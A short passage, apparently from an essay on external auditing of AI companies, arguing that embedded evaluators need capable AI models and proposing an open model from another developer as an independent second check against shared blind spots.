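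Finally, auditors need AI models about as capable as those the company uses. Embedded evaluators with employee-level tools may get such models as part of their access. That would partly answer Krell's objection, since six people with thousands of agents can read far more than six people alone. But they would then be auditing the company with its own models, including whatever blind spots those models share. As a second check, the evaluators could run an open model from another developer on the company's computers, so no records would have to leave the company. This model would probably be weaker than the company's best, but it could still detect simple problems such as an empty folder.
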